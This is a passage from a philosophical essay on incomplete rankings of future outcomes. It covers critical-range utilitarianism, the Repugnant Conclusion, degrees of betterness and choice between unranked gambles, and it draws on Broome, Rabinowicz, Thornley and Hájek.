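When the weights can vary only within limits, more correlation between goods doesn't always fix the order of more pairs. Foster and colleagues give an example with four options and two goods, in which they rearrange the scores of two options so that one is higher than the other on both goods. The number of pairs with a fixed order under all weights rises from two to three. But when e is 0.4, the number falls from four to three, because the improved option is too close to the two best ones to rank against them.

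High correlation between components also makes an index less useful. McGillivray criticised the HDI in 1991 because it ranked countries in much the same order as its components did, so combining them added little information. Foster and colleagues point out that this correlation also makes the HDI's rankings robust. The HDI is therefore a rather easy test for partial orderings, since any one of its dimensions would already give roughly the same order.

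### Futures whose goods pull apart

Health, education and income probably rise together partly because richer countries can pay for more hospitals and schools, and healthy, educated people earn more. We can't assume that anything similar links the goods in long-term futures. A civilisation that tried to maximise pleasure might end up with the world of constant bliss that Moorhouse and MacAskill describe, with almost no knowledge or friendship.

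Even among countries, the comparisons people are likely to argue about are much less secure than the average one. Only 4 of the 45 pairs among the top ten countries in 2004 had an order that no weights could reverse, and only 20 kept their order with e at 0.25. The 2025 figures show the same pattern further down the ranking. The twelve countries ranked 51st to 62nd form 66 pairs, and on the published figures one country is at least as good as the other on all three dimensions in only two of them (Seychelles against Saint Kitts and Nevis, and Bulgaria against Kazakhstan). When two countries have nearly the same total, a lead on one dimension usually comes with a shortfall on another.

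Choices between futures involve a similar selection. Planners normally drop any option that is worse than another on every good before serious discussion starts. Once they have dropped every dominated option, no remaining pair has an order that holds under all weights, even if many pairs did at the beginning. Any ranking of the remaining options has to come from limits on the weights.

Those limits can still settle a comparison if one difference is much larger than the other. Suppose two goods have equal baseline weights, and x leads by L on one and trails by M on the other. The limit on e is then (L − M)/(L + M), so x still ranks at least as high when e is 0.25 if L is at least five thirds of M. A claim such as "reducing extinction risk is best on all reasonable weights" would need a similarly lopsided difference if the best option for one good is not the best for another.

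But the sizes of L and M depend on the scales for the two goods. UNDP uses fixed minimum and maximum values to put health, education and income on scales from 0 to 1, and equal weights have a definite meaning only because of those scales. In the earlier example, if we multiply all scores for the third good by ten, y leads x at equal weights. The number of people in a future has no natural maximum, and freedom has no natural unit, so an evaluator would have to defend a scale for each before she could say what an e of 0.25 allows.

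## Adding people to the future: a range of critical levels

The welfare comparisons so far have mostly kept the number of people fixed. Futures can also differ in how many people ever live, so an evaluator has to decide how much adding a person is worth.

Many people think that creating a person with a moderately good life makes the world neither better nor worse. The philosopher John Broome calls this the intuition of neutrality, and illustrates it with a couple who could have a child but decide not to. Few people would think the couple are acting wrongly, or that the good life their child would have had is a reason to have the child that their own interests must outweigh. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality*, traces the idea back at least to Jan Narveson's slogan that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. Adding someone whose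 life is full of misery does make the world worse, and adding someone with a superb life may make it better, but between the two there is supposed to be a wide range of lives whose addition does neither.

### Why a single critical level looks arbitrary

Within that band, "neither better nor worse" cannot mean "equally good", because at most one level of welfare can be neutral in that sense. Suppose a possible person would have a welfare of either 4 or 7, and that adding her at either level would leave the world exactly as good as it would be without her. The two worlds that contain her would then be equally good. But she is better off at 7 and nobody else is affected, so the world with her at 7 is better.

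Critical-level utilitarianism uses a single such level, c, which it subtracts from each person's welfare before adding up the results. If zero represents a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it, setting c at zero gives the total view. Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2025), in *The structure of critical sets*, credit the theory to a 1984 paper by Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson.

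If c is 5, adding a life at 5.01 improves the world and adding a life at 4.99 makes it worse. Thornley (2022), in *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology*, points out that two such lives could both be long, with extreme highs and lows, and differ only by one extra hangnail. Yet one life without the hangnail would be better than any number of lives with it. Enough lives without the hangnail would also be better than any population of wonderful lives, while enough lives with it would be worse than any population of awful ones.

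Broome argued in 1992 that a single critical level is hard to identify and justify. Blackorby and Donaldson replied that year with a version that replaces the level with an interval, and later developed it with Walter Bossert.

### How a range ranks populations

The value of a population relative to a critical level c is the sum of everyone's welfare minus c:

(w₁ − c) + (w₂ − c) + … + (wₙ − c)

Critical-range utilitarianism ranks one population at least as high as another exactly when its value is at least as great for every critical level c in the range. This is the intersection ordering again, with critical levels in place of weightings. If a change raises total welfare by W and adds N people, the value of the world changes by W − cN. So c works as an exchange rate between total welfare and the number of people, and the world gets better only if total welfare rises by more than c for each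 person added.

When two populations are the same size, N is zero, so c drops out and the population with more total welfare is better. When they differ in size, we need not only a common unit for gains and losses, which was enough in the case of Nero and Rome, but also a measure of how good a whole life is, so that we can compare it with c.

Suppose the critical level c can be anywhere from 2 to 8. Adding N people at welfare 5 changes the value of the world by N(5 − c), which is 3N at c = 2 and −3N at c = 8. The outcomes with and without these people are therefore unranked, however large N is. Adding the same people at welfare 9 raises the value by at least N at every level in the range, so it makes the world better. The table compares these changes and three others with leaving things as they are.

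| Change | c = 2 | c = 5 | c = 8 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 100 people at 9 | +700 | +400 | +100 | better |
| Add 100 people at 5 | +300 | 0 | −300 | unranked |
| Add 100 people at 1 | −100 | −400 | −700 | worse |
| Add 100 people at 5; existing people lose 600 in total | −300 | −600 | −900 | worse |
| Add 1,000 people at 5; existing people lose 600 in total | +2,400 | −600 | −3,600 | unranked |

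For lives exactly at the ends of the range, the ranking depends on how we define "better". Adding a person at 8 raises the value for every c below 8 and leaves it unchanged at c = 8, so it is better on the definition above. Some philosophers call a population better only if its value is strictly greater for every c, which leaves the two outcomes unranked. Bossert and colleagues call the first theory critical-band utilitarianism and the second critical-range utilitarianism, and show that people have often wrongly treated them as the same. The theories agree if we leave 2 and 8 out of the range.

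### Broome's objection that neutrality is greedy

The last two rows of the table differ only in how many people are added at welfare 5. If adding N such people lowers existing people's total welfare by L, the value of the world changes by 3N − L at c = 2 and by −3N − L at c = 8. The change at c = 8 is always negative, so the result is never better. If N is at most L/3, the change at c = 2 is zero or negative, and the result is worse. If N is above L/3, the change at c = 2 is positive, so the outcomes are unranked. For a loss of 600, the result is worse with up to 200 new people and unranked with 201 or more.

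Adding enough people can also turn an improvement into an unranked change. If existing people gain 600 and N people are added at welfare 5, the result is better when N is at most 200 and unranked when N is larger.

Broome calls this kind of neutrality greedy because adding something neutral to something good or bad can make the whole neutral. He thinks a combination of something bad and something neutral should be bad. His example is global warming, which will kill many people and also change how many come into existence. If enough of those extra lives fall inside the range, warming might be neither good nor bad overall, a conclusion he finds "incredible". Harvard's summary of one of his talks, *John Broome, “Weighing Lives”*, extends the worry to all environmental and social policies that affect population.

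Rabinowicz replies that the objection depends on an ambiguity in the word "neutral". If a neutral change leaves the world exactly as good as before, then combining it with a harm should still leave us with a harm. But the intuition of neutrality is only that adding a person makes the world neither better nor worse. The world with 201 extra people at welfare 5 is unranked against the world without them, not equally good, and nothing follows about what happens when we combine this change with others.

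This reply shows that the view is consistent, but it gives up much of what made neutrality attractive. Broome thought the intuition was appealing because it implied that an added person's existence does not count against other values. If that were so, a government could weigh the costs of climate policy without working out how many people will be born. On the critical-range view, the government has to work this out, and the answer may leave it unable to rank its options.

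Broome's own theory has the same problem. He gives up the intuition of neutrality and holds that there is exactly one critical level, but that its location is vague. If the vagueness runs from 2 to 8, it is indeterminate whether a loss of 600 combined with 201 new people at 5 makes the world worse. Broome accepts that vagueness is just as greedy, and that knowing how to choose is just as hard on either view. Narrowing the range reduces greediness. With a range from 4.9 to 5.1, it would take more than 6,000 people at welfare 5 to cancel a loss of 600. But narrowing the range also gives up more of the idea that a wide band of lives is neutral.

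In *Population axiology and the possibility of a fourth category of absolute value*, Johan Gustafsson accepts greediness. He classes lives inside the range as "undistinguished", meaning not good, bad or neutral. Enough very short lives of this kind, he argues, can make a population so undistinguished that we cannot rank it against one with many very bad lives. He holds that this should not seem strange once we accept that the short lives are undistinguished. His position is coherent, but it gives someone who shares Broome's reaction to the climate example no new reason to give up that reaction.

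### Where the gaps come from

Broome also asks why adding people should leave any options unranked. Standard examples of unranked options involve a clash between different values, as when Sartre's student had to choose between fighting for his country and staying with his family. Adding a person involves no such clash, because if people have value, the larger population has more of it.

Rabinowicz answers that calling one outcome better than another means that everyone ought to prefer it, and that two outcomes are on a par if it is permissible to prefer either. It is reasonable to want to add people only if their welfare exceeds 3, and also reasonable to set the threshold at 7. Each critical level in the range corresponds to one permissible way of ranking worlds, and gaps appear where the permissible rankings differ. This account explains the gaps without appealing to a clash of values. It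 does not explain why thresholds of 3 and 7 are permissible and a threshold of 12 is not, so the range still needs a defence. In *On Parity and the Intuition of Neutrality*, Qizilbash defends both this account of parity and another that treats it as rough equality.

The exact ends of a range may look as arbitrary as a single exact level. Rabinowicz allows the ends to be vague. Broome argued against combining vagueness with gaps in the ranking. Suppose it is unclear whether the range stops at 8 or a little higher. Then it is unclear whether adding someone at 8.2 improves the world, but clear that it does not make the world worse. Broome held that this cannot happen, because if it is unclear whether one thing is better than another, it must also be unclear whether the second is better than the first.

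In Erik Carlson's counterexample, two philosophers are equally good in every way except that one has more rhetorical skill, and it is unclear whether rhetorical skill makes someone a better philosopher. It is then unclear whether the more eloquent one is better, but the other is clearly not better. Rabinowicz thinks that the case of adding someone near the top of the range has much the same structure, and Broome has acknowledged the force of Carlson's criticism.

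### The Repugnant Conclusion as the range widens

Derek Parfit named the Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that any population of wonderful lives is worse than some much larger population of lives barely worth living. The total view implies it because enough lives of small positive value add up to more than any fixed total. It also implies a negative counterpart, that any population of awful lives is better than some much larger population of lives barely worth not living.

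A wider range can avoid both conclusions, but it leaves some other populations unranked. The table compares a large enough population of mild lives with 100 extreme ones. Wonderful lives are at 50, awful lives at −50, lives barely worth living at 1, and lives barely worth not living at −1.

| Critical range | Lives at 1 against 100 wonderful lives | Lives at −1 against 100 awful lives | Lives at 1 against 100 awful lives |
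|---|---|---|---|
| 0 only (total view) | better | worse | better |
| 2 to 8 | worse | worse | worse |
| 0 to 8 | unranked | worse | unranked |
| −8 to 8 | unranked | unranked | unranked |

The range from 2 to 8 avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, but its last entry is terrible. Adding 521 lives at 1 is worse than adding ten awful lives at every critical level in the range, because a life at 1, though worth living, falls below the whole range and so makes the world worse. Population ethicists call this the Sadistic Conclusion. Any theory whose whole range lies above the welfare of the least good lives worth living implies it.

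If the range extends down to zero, the theory leaves these options unranked instead of giving this verdict. To avoid the negative counterpart as well, the range has to include levels below zero. Adding a life that is slightly bad for the person who lives it then no longer makes the world worse. A range of −8 to 8 avoids all the unwelcome conclusions in the table, but it no longer implies that any number of lives worth living is better than 100 awful ones. Most people would want to keep that judgement, which fails when the population of lives worth living is large.

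So far, zero has been a single point separating lives that are good for people from lives that are bad for them. Rabinowicz and Gustafsson suggest that a whole range of lives may be neither good nor bad for the people who live them, and that this range is the critical range. Adding a life then improves the world exactly when the life is good for the person living it. Any number of good lives is better than any number of bad ones, so the view avoids the Sadistic Conclusion. Enough barely good lives are still better than any population of wonderful ones, but this is easier to accept because a barely good life is now far better than a barely bad one.

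### Thornley's objections

Thornley raises six objections to theories that use a critical level or a critical range, and argues that each version faces at least three of them. Repugnance, sadism and the jump caused by a hangnail were discussed above. The others apply to ranges even if we adopt Rabinowicz's and Gustafsson's proposal.

One problem is a sharper form of greediness. Consider people whose lives contain some happiness, a period of dreamless sleep, and nothing bad. If these lives have a welfare of 5 and the range is 2 to 8, adding enough of them can cancel any amount of good. Start with 100 wonderful lives at 50 and add 3,334 of these mild lives. At c = 8 this population's value is −5,802, slightly below the −5,800 of a population of 100 awful lives. The first population contains nothing bad and the second might contain nothing good, but on this theory the first is not better. Moving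 the range does not solve the problem, because wherever it lies, it will contain either some lives with nothing bad in them or some lives with nothing good in them. In the second case, enough mild suffering can cancel any amount of badness.

Another objection concerns lives just above and just below the top of the range. At c = 8, a life at 8.01 has positive value and a life at 7.99 has negative value, so no number of people at 7.99 can be better than one person at 8.01. If these are all lives of pure happiness that differ in length by only a second or so, the larger population could contain a billion times as much total happiness and still not be better.

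Thornley's last objection is that a critical range leaves gaps in the ranking only between populations of different sizes, because the critical level c cancels out when the sizes are equal. But people also find it hard to rank a turbulent life against a drab one of "Muzak and potatoes", and adding ketchup to the drab life does not settle the ranking. A critical range cannot explain this gap, so its supporters need a second source of incompleteness.

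His alternative is to place the imprecision in the value of each life. In the simplest version, a life with happiness h and suffering s has value rh − (1 − r)s, where r is the weight on happiness. He adds up these values for a population, and ranks lives and populations by the intersection ordering over all admissible r. If r runs from 0.4 to 0.6, a life with h = 8 and s = 7 is worth between −1 and 2, so the world with that life added is unranked against the world without it. A life with h = 1 and no suffering is worth between 0.4 and 0.6, so adding it makes the world better. A blank life, with no happiness or suffering, is worth zero, so adding it leaves the world equally good.

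This solves the problem of painless lives, since only lives that contain some suffering can cancel a good, and only lives that contain some happiness can cancel a harm. It also allows gaps between single lives. But it implies a form of the Repugnant Conclusion, because enough lives with a tiny amount of pleasure and no pain are better than any population of wonderful lives. Thornley pictures such a life as dreamless sleep plus a gumdrop's worth of pleasure, and he no longer finds the conclusion so repugnant. Greediness still remains for mixed lives. With these weights, a life makes the world better only if it contains at least one and a half times as much happiness as suffering, and worse only if it contains at most two thirds as much. Ordinary human lives contain plenty of both, so many of them could fall between these ratios.

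### What the range implies for human survival

Suppose that if humanity survives, N people will live in the future with an average welfare of m. Leaving aside the people alive today, survival changes the value of the world by N(m − c), where c is the critical level. If critical levels range from 2 to 8, survival is better than extinction on every level when m is above 8 and worse on every level when m is below 2. When m is between 2 and 8, the two are unranked. N doesn't affect the ranking. If m is 5, multiplying N by a million multiplies both the gain at c = 2 and the loss at c = 8 by a million, so survival and extinction remain unranked.

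A very large future population can weaken the case for survival. Suppose extinction would deprive people alive today of 160 billion units of welfare, or 20 units for each of 8 billion people. If each future person would have welfare 5, survival is better with up to about 53 billion future people. Beyond that number, their lives cancel the benefit to people already alive, and survival and extinction are unranked.

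Nobody knows what average welfare will be, so the evaluator has to compare expected values. For each critical level c, she subtracts c times the expected number of people from expected total welfare. The comparison with extinction therefore depends on expected total welfare divided by expected population, which gives more weight to futures with more people. Suppose there is an even chance of 100 billion people at welfare 4 and of 900 billion people at welfare 10. Expected total welfare is 4,700 billion and expected population is 500 billion, which gives 9.4 per person. This is above the range, so the gamble is better than extinction on every critical level. The figure is higher than the plain average of 4 and 10, which is 7 and falls inside the range, because the larger population is also the happier one. If the two welfare levels were swapped, the figure would be 4.6 and the gamble would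 be unranked.

The happy, free future that Moorhouse and MacAskill describe would probably lie above any plausible range, but a future in which most lives resemble an average life today might not. Thornley's version depends instead on the balance of happiness and suffering within lives. With his illustrative weights, expected happiness across the whole future would have to be at least one and a half times expected suffering for survival to count as better. In both cases, anyone who wants to call survival better has to argue that future lives will go well enough or that the range should be narrower.

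## A sequence from a small happy population to a vast poor one: supervaluation and degrees of betterness

The total view implies the Repugnant Conclusion, but a weaker assumption seems to imply it too. Consider a sequence of populations that begins with people who all have excellent lives. Each later population is much larger than the one before, but its members are very slightly worse off, until everyone has a life barely worth living. At each step, the gain in numbers seems to more than make up for the loss in welfare. If each population is better than the one before, and "better" is transitive, the last population is better than the first.

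Parfit called this the Continuum Argument. Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2024), in *Incommensurability, the sequence argument, and the Pareto principle*, prefer the name "Sequence Argument", since it needs only a finite number of steps. They give it two premises:

- Quantity: for any number of people at one positive welfare level, some larger number of people at a slightly lower positive level would be better.
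- Finite Fine-grainedness: a finite number of slight losses, such as a minor pain or a minute less of life, leads from any welfare level down to any other.

Parfit (2016), in *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, points out that a chain of small differences also connects human beings to the earliest sentient animals. By the same argument, enough animals with slight pleasures, like those of a lizard in the sun, would be better than many people living the best human lives.

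Some philosophers accept the Repugnant Conclusion, and Larry Temkin avoids it by denying that "better" is transitive. Parfit keeps transitivity and rejects Quantity.

### Parfit's imprecise equality

Parfit thinks neighbouring populations in the sequence may be "imprecisely equally good", which leaves them unranked, like the lawyer's and clarinettist's careers in Raz's example. The legal career is no worse than the musical one, and the musical one is no worse than a slightly improved legal career, but the original legal career is worse than the improved one. "No worse than" is therefore not transitive in such cases, so each population in the sequence can be no worse than the one before it even though the last is worse than the first.

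He says only that neither a slight loss of quality nor a gain in numbers outweighs the other. He does not have to say that the loss outweighs any gain in numbers, which would be very hard to believe.

*Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion* (Hájek and Rabinowicz 2021) notes, citing Toby Handfield, that one gap in the sequence is not enough. Suppose the only gap is between the fifth and sixth populations, and every other step is an improvement. The sixth is then worse than the last, the last is worse than the first, and the first is worse than the fifth. So the sixth is worse than the fifth, which means there is no gap between them. This reasoning fails if there are two or more gaps.

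At least some of the gaps must also be "persistent", as Rabinowicz calls them in *Can Parfit's Appeal to Incommensurabilities Block the Continuum Argument*. If adding enough people to the sixth population made it better than the fifth, we could enlarge it and every later population, and the argument would work again. Persistent gaps are unusual. In the example of welfare and freedom, a large enough improvement to A made it better than B.

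### Eleven populations and ten orderings

Hájek and Rabinowicz show how a set of complete rankings can produce persistent gaps. To apply their recipe, let the first population have 1 million people at welfare 51. Each later population has ten times as many people, at a welfare level 5 units lower. The eleventh has 10 quadrillion people at welfare 1. Total welfare rises at every step. (A realistic sequence would have many more steps and much smaller losses.)

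Now take ten orderings, each with a different threshold of quality, from 48.5 down to 3.5 in steps of 5. Each ordering ranks populations by the number of lives above its threshold and breaks ties by total welfare.

| Ordering | Threshold | Populations from best to worst | Step that makes things worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 48.5 | 1, 11, 10, 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 | 1 to 2 |
| 2nd | 43.5 | 2, 1, 11, 10, 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3 | 2 to 3 |
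| 5th | 28.5 | 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 11, 10, 9, 8, 7, 6 | 5 to 6 |
| 10th | 3.5 | 10, 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 11 | 10 to 11 |

Each step crosses the threshold on just one ordering, so it is an improvement according to the other nine. But the first population is above every threshold and the last is below them all, so the first is better than the last on all ten orderings. The gaps between neighbours are persistent, because no number of people below a threshold can make up for losing all the lives above it.

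Hájek and Rabinowicz imagine a few people who spend their lives listening to Bach, more who listen to Strauss, still more who listen to Kenny G, and a huge number who listen to the local army band. Everyone agrees that a life of muzak is drab and that music turns into muzak somewhere in this sequence, but they disagree about where.

The intersection ordering of these ten rankings contains only one of the 55 possible comparisons, that the first population is better than the last. This is enough to deny the Repugnant Conclusion here, but it leaves all but the last of the eleven populations maximal.

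### Vagueness, permissible preferences and real gaps

Supervaluation treats the ten orderings as sharpenings, the precise rankings that a vague word like "better" allows. A sentence is definitely true if it is true on every sharpening and definitely false if it is false on every one. "Some step makes things worse" is true on all ten, so it is definitely true. "The step from the fifth population to the sixth makes things worse" is true only on the fifth ordering, so it is neither definitely true nor definitely false. The same goes for every other step.

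A heap of sand is similar. If we remove one grain at a time, it stops being a heap at some point, but no single grain definitely makes the difference. Someone who accepts this can reject Quantity without having to say which step fails. Accepting this may be difficult, though, because we normally expect that if some step fails, there is a particular step that definitely fails.

The same ten orderings might also be read as the preferences a person may reasonably have, or as representing real gaps in value. These readings differ on whether it is true to say of two neighbouring populations that "one of these is better or they are equally good".

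| Reading | The sentence | Someone who swaps the first population for the second, the second for the third, and so on to the last |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness about which ranking is correct | Definitely true, but it is not definite which is better | Definitely makes one wrong swap, but no swap is definitely the wrong one |
| Permissible preferences | False | Cannot have kept one permissible ordering throughout |
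| Real gaps in value | False | Never takes a worse population in exchange for a better one |

Broome defends the vagueness reading in a chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's collection *Value Incommensurability*. Each sharpening is a complete ranking, so on each one, any two populations are equally good or one is better than the other.

On Rabinowicz's account, one population is better than another only if it ranks higher on every permissible ordering, and two are equally good only if they rank equally on all of them. Neighbouring populations in the sequence meet neither condition.

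Parfit also thinks the sentence can be false, but he does not start from permissible preferences. He says that imprecision comes neither from vague concepts nor from ignorance of the facts. In *Parity, Imprecise Comparability, and the Repugnant Conclusion*, Chang compares his idea with her own notion of parity by contrasting both with a "standard view" that makes two claims. The first is that a scale of units can measure every difference between cardinally ranked items. The second is that items can be ranked only as "better", "worse" or "equally good". Anyone who thinks that parity is a fourth relation rejects the second claim.

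The readings also have different implications for someone who makes all ten swaps and ends up with the last population, which is worse than the first on every ordering. On the vagueness reading, if she ought always to choose the better population, exactly one of her swaps is wrong on each sharpening. On Rabinowicz's reading, she must have changed her preferences or acted against them. If she had kept the fifth ordering throughout, for example, she would have stopped at the fifth population, which is best on that ordering. If the gaps are real, no single swap is a mistake, even though together they leave her with a worse population.

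Broome uses a two-step version of this problem to argue for vagueness. Sartre's student turns down a fairly safe route to Britain to stay with his mother, and the next day leaves her by a more dangerous route. Rabinowicz can say that no permissible ordering supports both choices. Broome replies that people can rationally reconsider their preferences, so this does little to keep the student from making both. He also thinks there should be more reason to refuse the dangerous route than the safe one. Vagueness allows this because permissibility can come in degrees. But if there are real gaps between staying and each route, both routes seem to stand in exactly the same relation to staying.

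Broome admits that his more formal arguments against real gaps are inconclusive. One of them is the principle about unclear comparisons that Carlson challenged with his example of two philosophers. Broome now accepts another counterexample, from Luke Elson. When choosing a holiday destination, Elson prefers any large country to any country that is not large, and has no other preferences based on size. France is a borderline case of a large country and Ireland is definitely not large, so it is unclear whether France is better than Ireland, but Ireland is definitely not better than France.

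### Degrees of betterness

Hájek and Rabinowicz measure how close one item comes to being better than another. In the simplest version, x's degree of betterness over y is the share of permissible orderings on which x ranks higher (ties could count as half). x is better than y if the share is 1, and "almost better" if it is slightly below 1. It may be impossible to rank Einstein and Bach as geniuses, but it is easier to rank Einstein above Chopin, easier still to rank him above Schumann, and easy to rank him above Salieri.

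When people compare Einstein with Bach, they feel torn or disagree with each other, but at each step in the sequence most people think they see an improvement. Parfit did not explain this difference. Hájek and Rabinowicz suggest that each population is either better or almost better than the one before, and that people mistake "almost better" for "better".

"Almost better" is not transitive, because the small disagreements at each step add up. The second population beats the first on nine orderings, the third beats it on eight, the sixth on five and the eleventh on none. If each population fails to beat the previous one on at most a share e of the orderings, the population after m steps fails to beat the first on at most a share m × e. Reaching a population that is worse than the first on every ordering therefore takes at least 1/e steps, which is ten when e is a tenth and a hundred when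 e is a hundredth.

Voting can produce the same pattern. In Condorcet's paradox, three voters each have a consistent ranking of three options, yet majorities prefer the second option to the first, the third to the second and the first to the third. Hájek and Rabinowicz compare permissible orderings to members of a jury.

Arrhenius and Stefánsson ask what someone should choose when one option is almost better than another. If they should choose the almost better one, a series of pairwise choices leads to the last population, and the Repugnant Conclusion returns as a claim about what to do. But when all eleven populations are available, this rule would forbid every option, because each of the first ten is followed by one that is almost better, and the last is worse than the first. Anyone who wants to use degrees of betterness to guide choice therefore needs a more complicated rule.

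### Whether gaps are needed at all

If populations at each new level can grow without limit, any complete and transitive ranking that puts the last population below the first must have a threshold, a step where no gain in numbers can make up for a slight loss. If more people could make up for the loss at every step, transitivity would put the last population above the first. Each permissible ordering therefore still has a threshold, but Hájek and Rabinowicz let its place in the sequence vary from one ordering to another.

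Broome (2025), in *The Continuum Fallacy in Moral Philosophy*, concludes that gaps play no part in avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion. He distinguishes two claims. The first is that for any population, some reduction in welfare is small enough for a gain in numbers to outweigh it. The second is that a finite series of reductions, each outweighed by a gain in numbers, leads to a low level of welfare. Only the second implies the Repugnant Conclusion, because under the first the reductions might shrink so fast that welfare never reaches a low level.

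For instance, suppose we score populations with good lives by their welfare level minus 10/n, where n is the number of people in millions. One million people at 51 score 41, and ten million at 46 score 45, so the larger population is better. A large enough increase in population can always make up for some further loss of welfare. But no population at welfare 41 or below can rank above the first, whatever its size. This ranking is complete and precise, and it avoids the Repugnant Conclusion.

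Arrhenius and Stefánsson's two premises do imply the second claim, so their version of the argument is valid. Broome thinks people find the second claim attractive only because they confuse it with the first.

He is right that a complete ranking can block the argument, so the sequence does not prove that rankings have gaps. However, a complete ranking has to put the failure at an exact place in any given sequence, and it is hard to see what would make one place correct. Broome thinks there could be such a place even if we could never find it. He imagines a row of coins, each too close in weight to the next for any scale to tell them apart. One of them is still the last to weigh more than the average. The average weight determines which coin that is, but nothing comparable seems to determine where numbers stop making up for quality. Gaps or vagueness help explain why no exact place seems correct,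 even though they aren't needed to avoid the conclusion.

### Arrhenius and Stefánsson's argument from Pareto

Arrhenius and Stefánsson accept that degrees of betterness improve on Parfit's reply, but they offer another route to the Repugnant Conclusion, whose premises they find harder to deny. Each stage of this route has two steps. Suppose A, the first population in the example, has 1 million people at 51. A+ has 1 million people at 52 and another 100 million at 40. B has as many people as A+, all at 46.

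- Dominance Addition says that A+ is better than A, since raising everyone's welfare and adding people with lives worth living makes a population better.
- Inequality Aversion says that if the worse-off group is large enough, it is better for everyone to have the same welfare at some level above that group's. This makes B better than A+.

B is therefore better than A, and repeating the two steps leads to a vast population with lives barely worth living. No step requires us to accept that making everyone's life slightly worse can be an improvement.

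Someone who wants to block this argument with gaps could reject Dominance Addition. A person who cares a great deal about equality might prefer A to A+, and if that preference is permissible, A+ is only almost better. Arrhenius and Stefánsson show that this leads to trouble with the Pareto principle. Consider three smaller populations:

| Population | Members |
|---|---|
| A′ | 100 people at 10 |
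| A′+ | 100 people at 12 and 100 people at 20 |
| B′ | 200 people at 11 |

If concern about inequality can justify preferring A to A+, it can presumably justify preferring A′ to A′+, or at least do so for some similar pair. B′ should rank above A′ on every ordering, since it has more people, all of them are better off, and there is no inequality. Any ordering that puts A′ above A′+ must therefore put B′ above A′+ too, so on that ordering lowering everyone in A′+ to 11 is an improvement. A′+ is then not better than B′, although the two populations are the same size and everyone in A′+ is better off than anyone in B′.

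Rejecting only Dominance Addition has a further drawback. Compare A with a mixed population in which 1 million people have welfare 52 and a vast number have lives barely worth living. Inequality Aversion implies that a population in which everyone has the same welfare, just above the lower level, would be better than the mixed one. If A is better than this equal population on every ordering, it is also better than the mixed one on every ordering, so Dominance Addition fails on all of them in this case.

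The threshold orderings described earlier avoid both problems by violating Inequality Aversion instead. On all ten, A+ is better than A, and raising everyone's welfare in a fixed population is always an improvement. B is better than A+ on nine of them and worse only on the first, where A+ has a million lives above 48.5 and B has none. Parfit had already given this kind of answer to a similar argument. He granted that the failure of the equalising step is not plausible in itself, but thought it less implausible than the Repugnant Conclusion.

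On the first ordering, reducing one person's welfare from 49 to 48 still makes things worse, even if it raises a trillion people from 1 to 2. The other nine orderings count this as an improvement, so the change is almost better but not better. Arrhenius and Stefánsson find this too implausible to accept. Their argument from Pareto therefore works against a defence based on equality, while anyone who relies on thresholds must deny that an enormous benefit to the worst-off is an improvement. Spreading the thresholds over ten orderings makes each denial less firm but does not remove any of them.

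### Does counting orderings put weights on the weightings?

Degrees of betterness seem to require deciding which admissible weightings matter most, because a share of orderings depends on how much each one counts. Someone who uses the intersection ordering does not have to make that decision.

The welfare and freedom example shows how much this matters. The admissible weights on welfare ran from 0.4 to 0.7, and A overtook B at 3/7. Apart from the tie at 3/7, these weights produce only two rankings of the three futures, one with A first and one with B first. There are several ways to calculate the share of support for A over B.

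| What we measure | Share in favour of A |
|---|---|
| Number of different rankings | 50% |
| Range of the weight on welfare | 90% |
| Range of the weight on welfare divided by the weight on freedom | 95% |
| Range of the weight on freedom divided by the weight on welfare | 84% |

All four use the same admissible weightings. Counting rankings has a further problem, because the answer depends on which other options are listed. If we add a fourth future that changes places with C when the weight on welfare is 0.55, the ranking with A first splits into two, and support for A rises to two thirds.

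Hájek and Rabinowicz allow some orderings to have more weight than others, for instance because they strike a more reasonable balance between quality and numbers. They treat these weights as basic and choose them to fit the comparisons we already accept. This makes the theory consistent with our judgements but cannot provide independent support for them. If someone doubts that the sixth population is almost better than the fifth, pointing to weights chosen to give this result will not persuade her. A supporter of supervaluation who measures how close a sentence is to being definitely true has the same problem.

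The weights do not make the partial ordering complete. An evaluator with weights over value functions on a common scale could average the functions to get a complete ranking. But Hájek and Rabinowicz's orderings do not include strengths of preference, so they cannot be averaged in this way, and ranking by weighted majority can produce cycles.

Some comparisons of degree don't need weights. The second population is better than the first on every ordering except the first ordering, and the third population is better than the first on every ordering except the first and second orderings. So however we weight the orderings, the second population is at least as close to being better than the first as the third is, and it is closer if the second ordering has any weight. Broome's chapter uses the same idea to grade vague properties. But without weights, degrees of betterness are only partially ordered.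 For example, we cannot say whether the step from the first population to the second is closer to being an improvement than the step from the second to the third, because the two steps fail on different orderings.

If "almost better" requires more than 90% support, no choice of weights can make all ten steps qualify. Each ordering counts against exactly one step, so the weights against the ten steps add up to 100%, and at least one step must have 10% or more of the weight against it.

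## A coin toss between unranked outcomes

The intersection ordering compares outcomes, but people who act for the long term choose policies without knowing which future will result. They need a ranking of gambles, options whose outcome depends on chance, and even a complete ranking of outcomes does not provide one. Someone who prefers gold to silver and silver to bronze still has to decide whether an even chance of gold or bronze is better than silver for certain. Expected utility theory ranks gambles by giving each outcome a number and averaging. As Bales, Cohen and Handfield point out in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, the theory gives no guidance to anyone whose ranking has gaps. Unranked outcomes such as A and B cannot each have a single number, because then one number would be higher or the two would be equal.

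Bales and colleagues think that decision theory should change to accommodate such people. They argue that nobody can do enough computation to keep coherent preferences over infinitely many outcomes, so nobody can satisfy a theory that requires them. Some rules work without expected values, but they are crude. Maximin, for instance, picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Almost any real option might end in the same disaster, so maximin would permit nearly everything.

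### Hare's puzzle

The philosopher Caspar Hare (2010) found a case in which two natural ways of comparing gambles conflict. *Take the sugar* starts from preferences like those in Raz's career example. Hare has no preference between A and B. He prefers A+, a slightly improved A, to A, and B+, a slightly improved B, to B, but he still has no preference between A and B+ or between A+ and B.

*Parity, Prospects, and Predominance* (Doody 2019) presents the puzzle with holidays. A is a free ski trip and B is a free beach trip. Someone tosses a fair coin to decide which voucher goes in a large box and which in a smaller one, then adds a dollar to the large box. A traveller who does not know how the coin landed may take one box.

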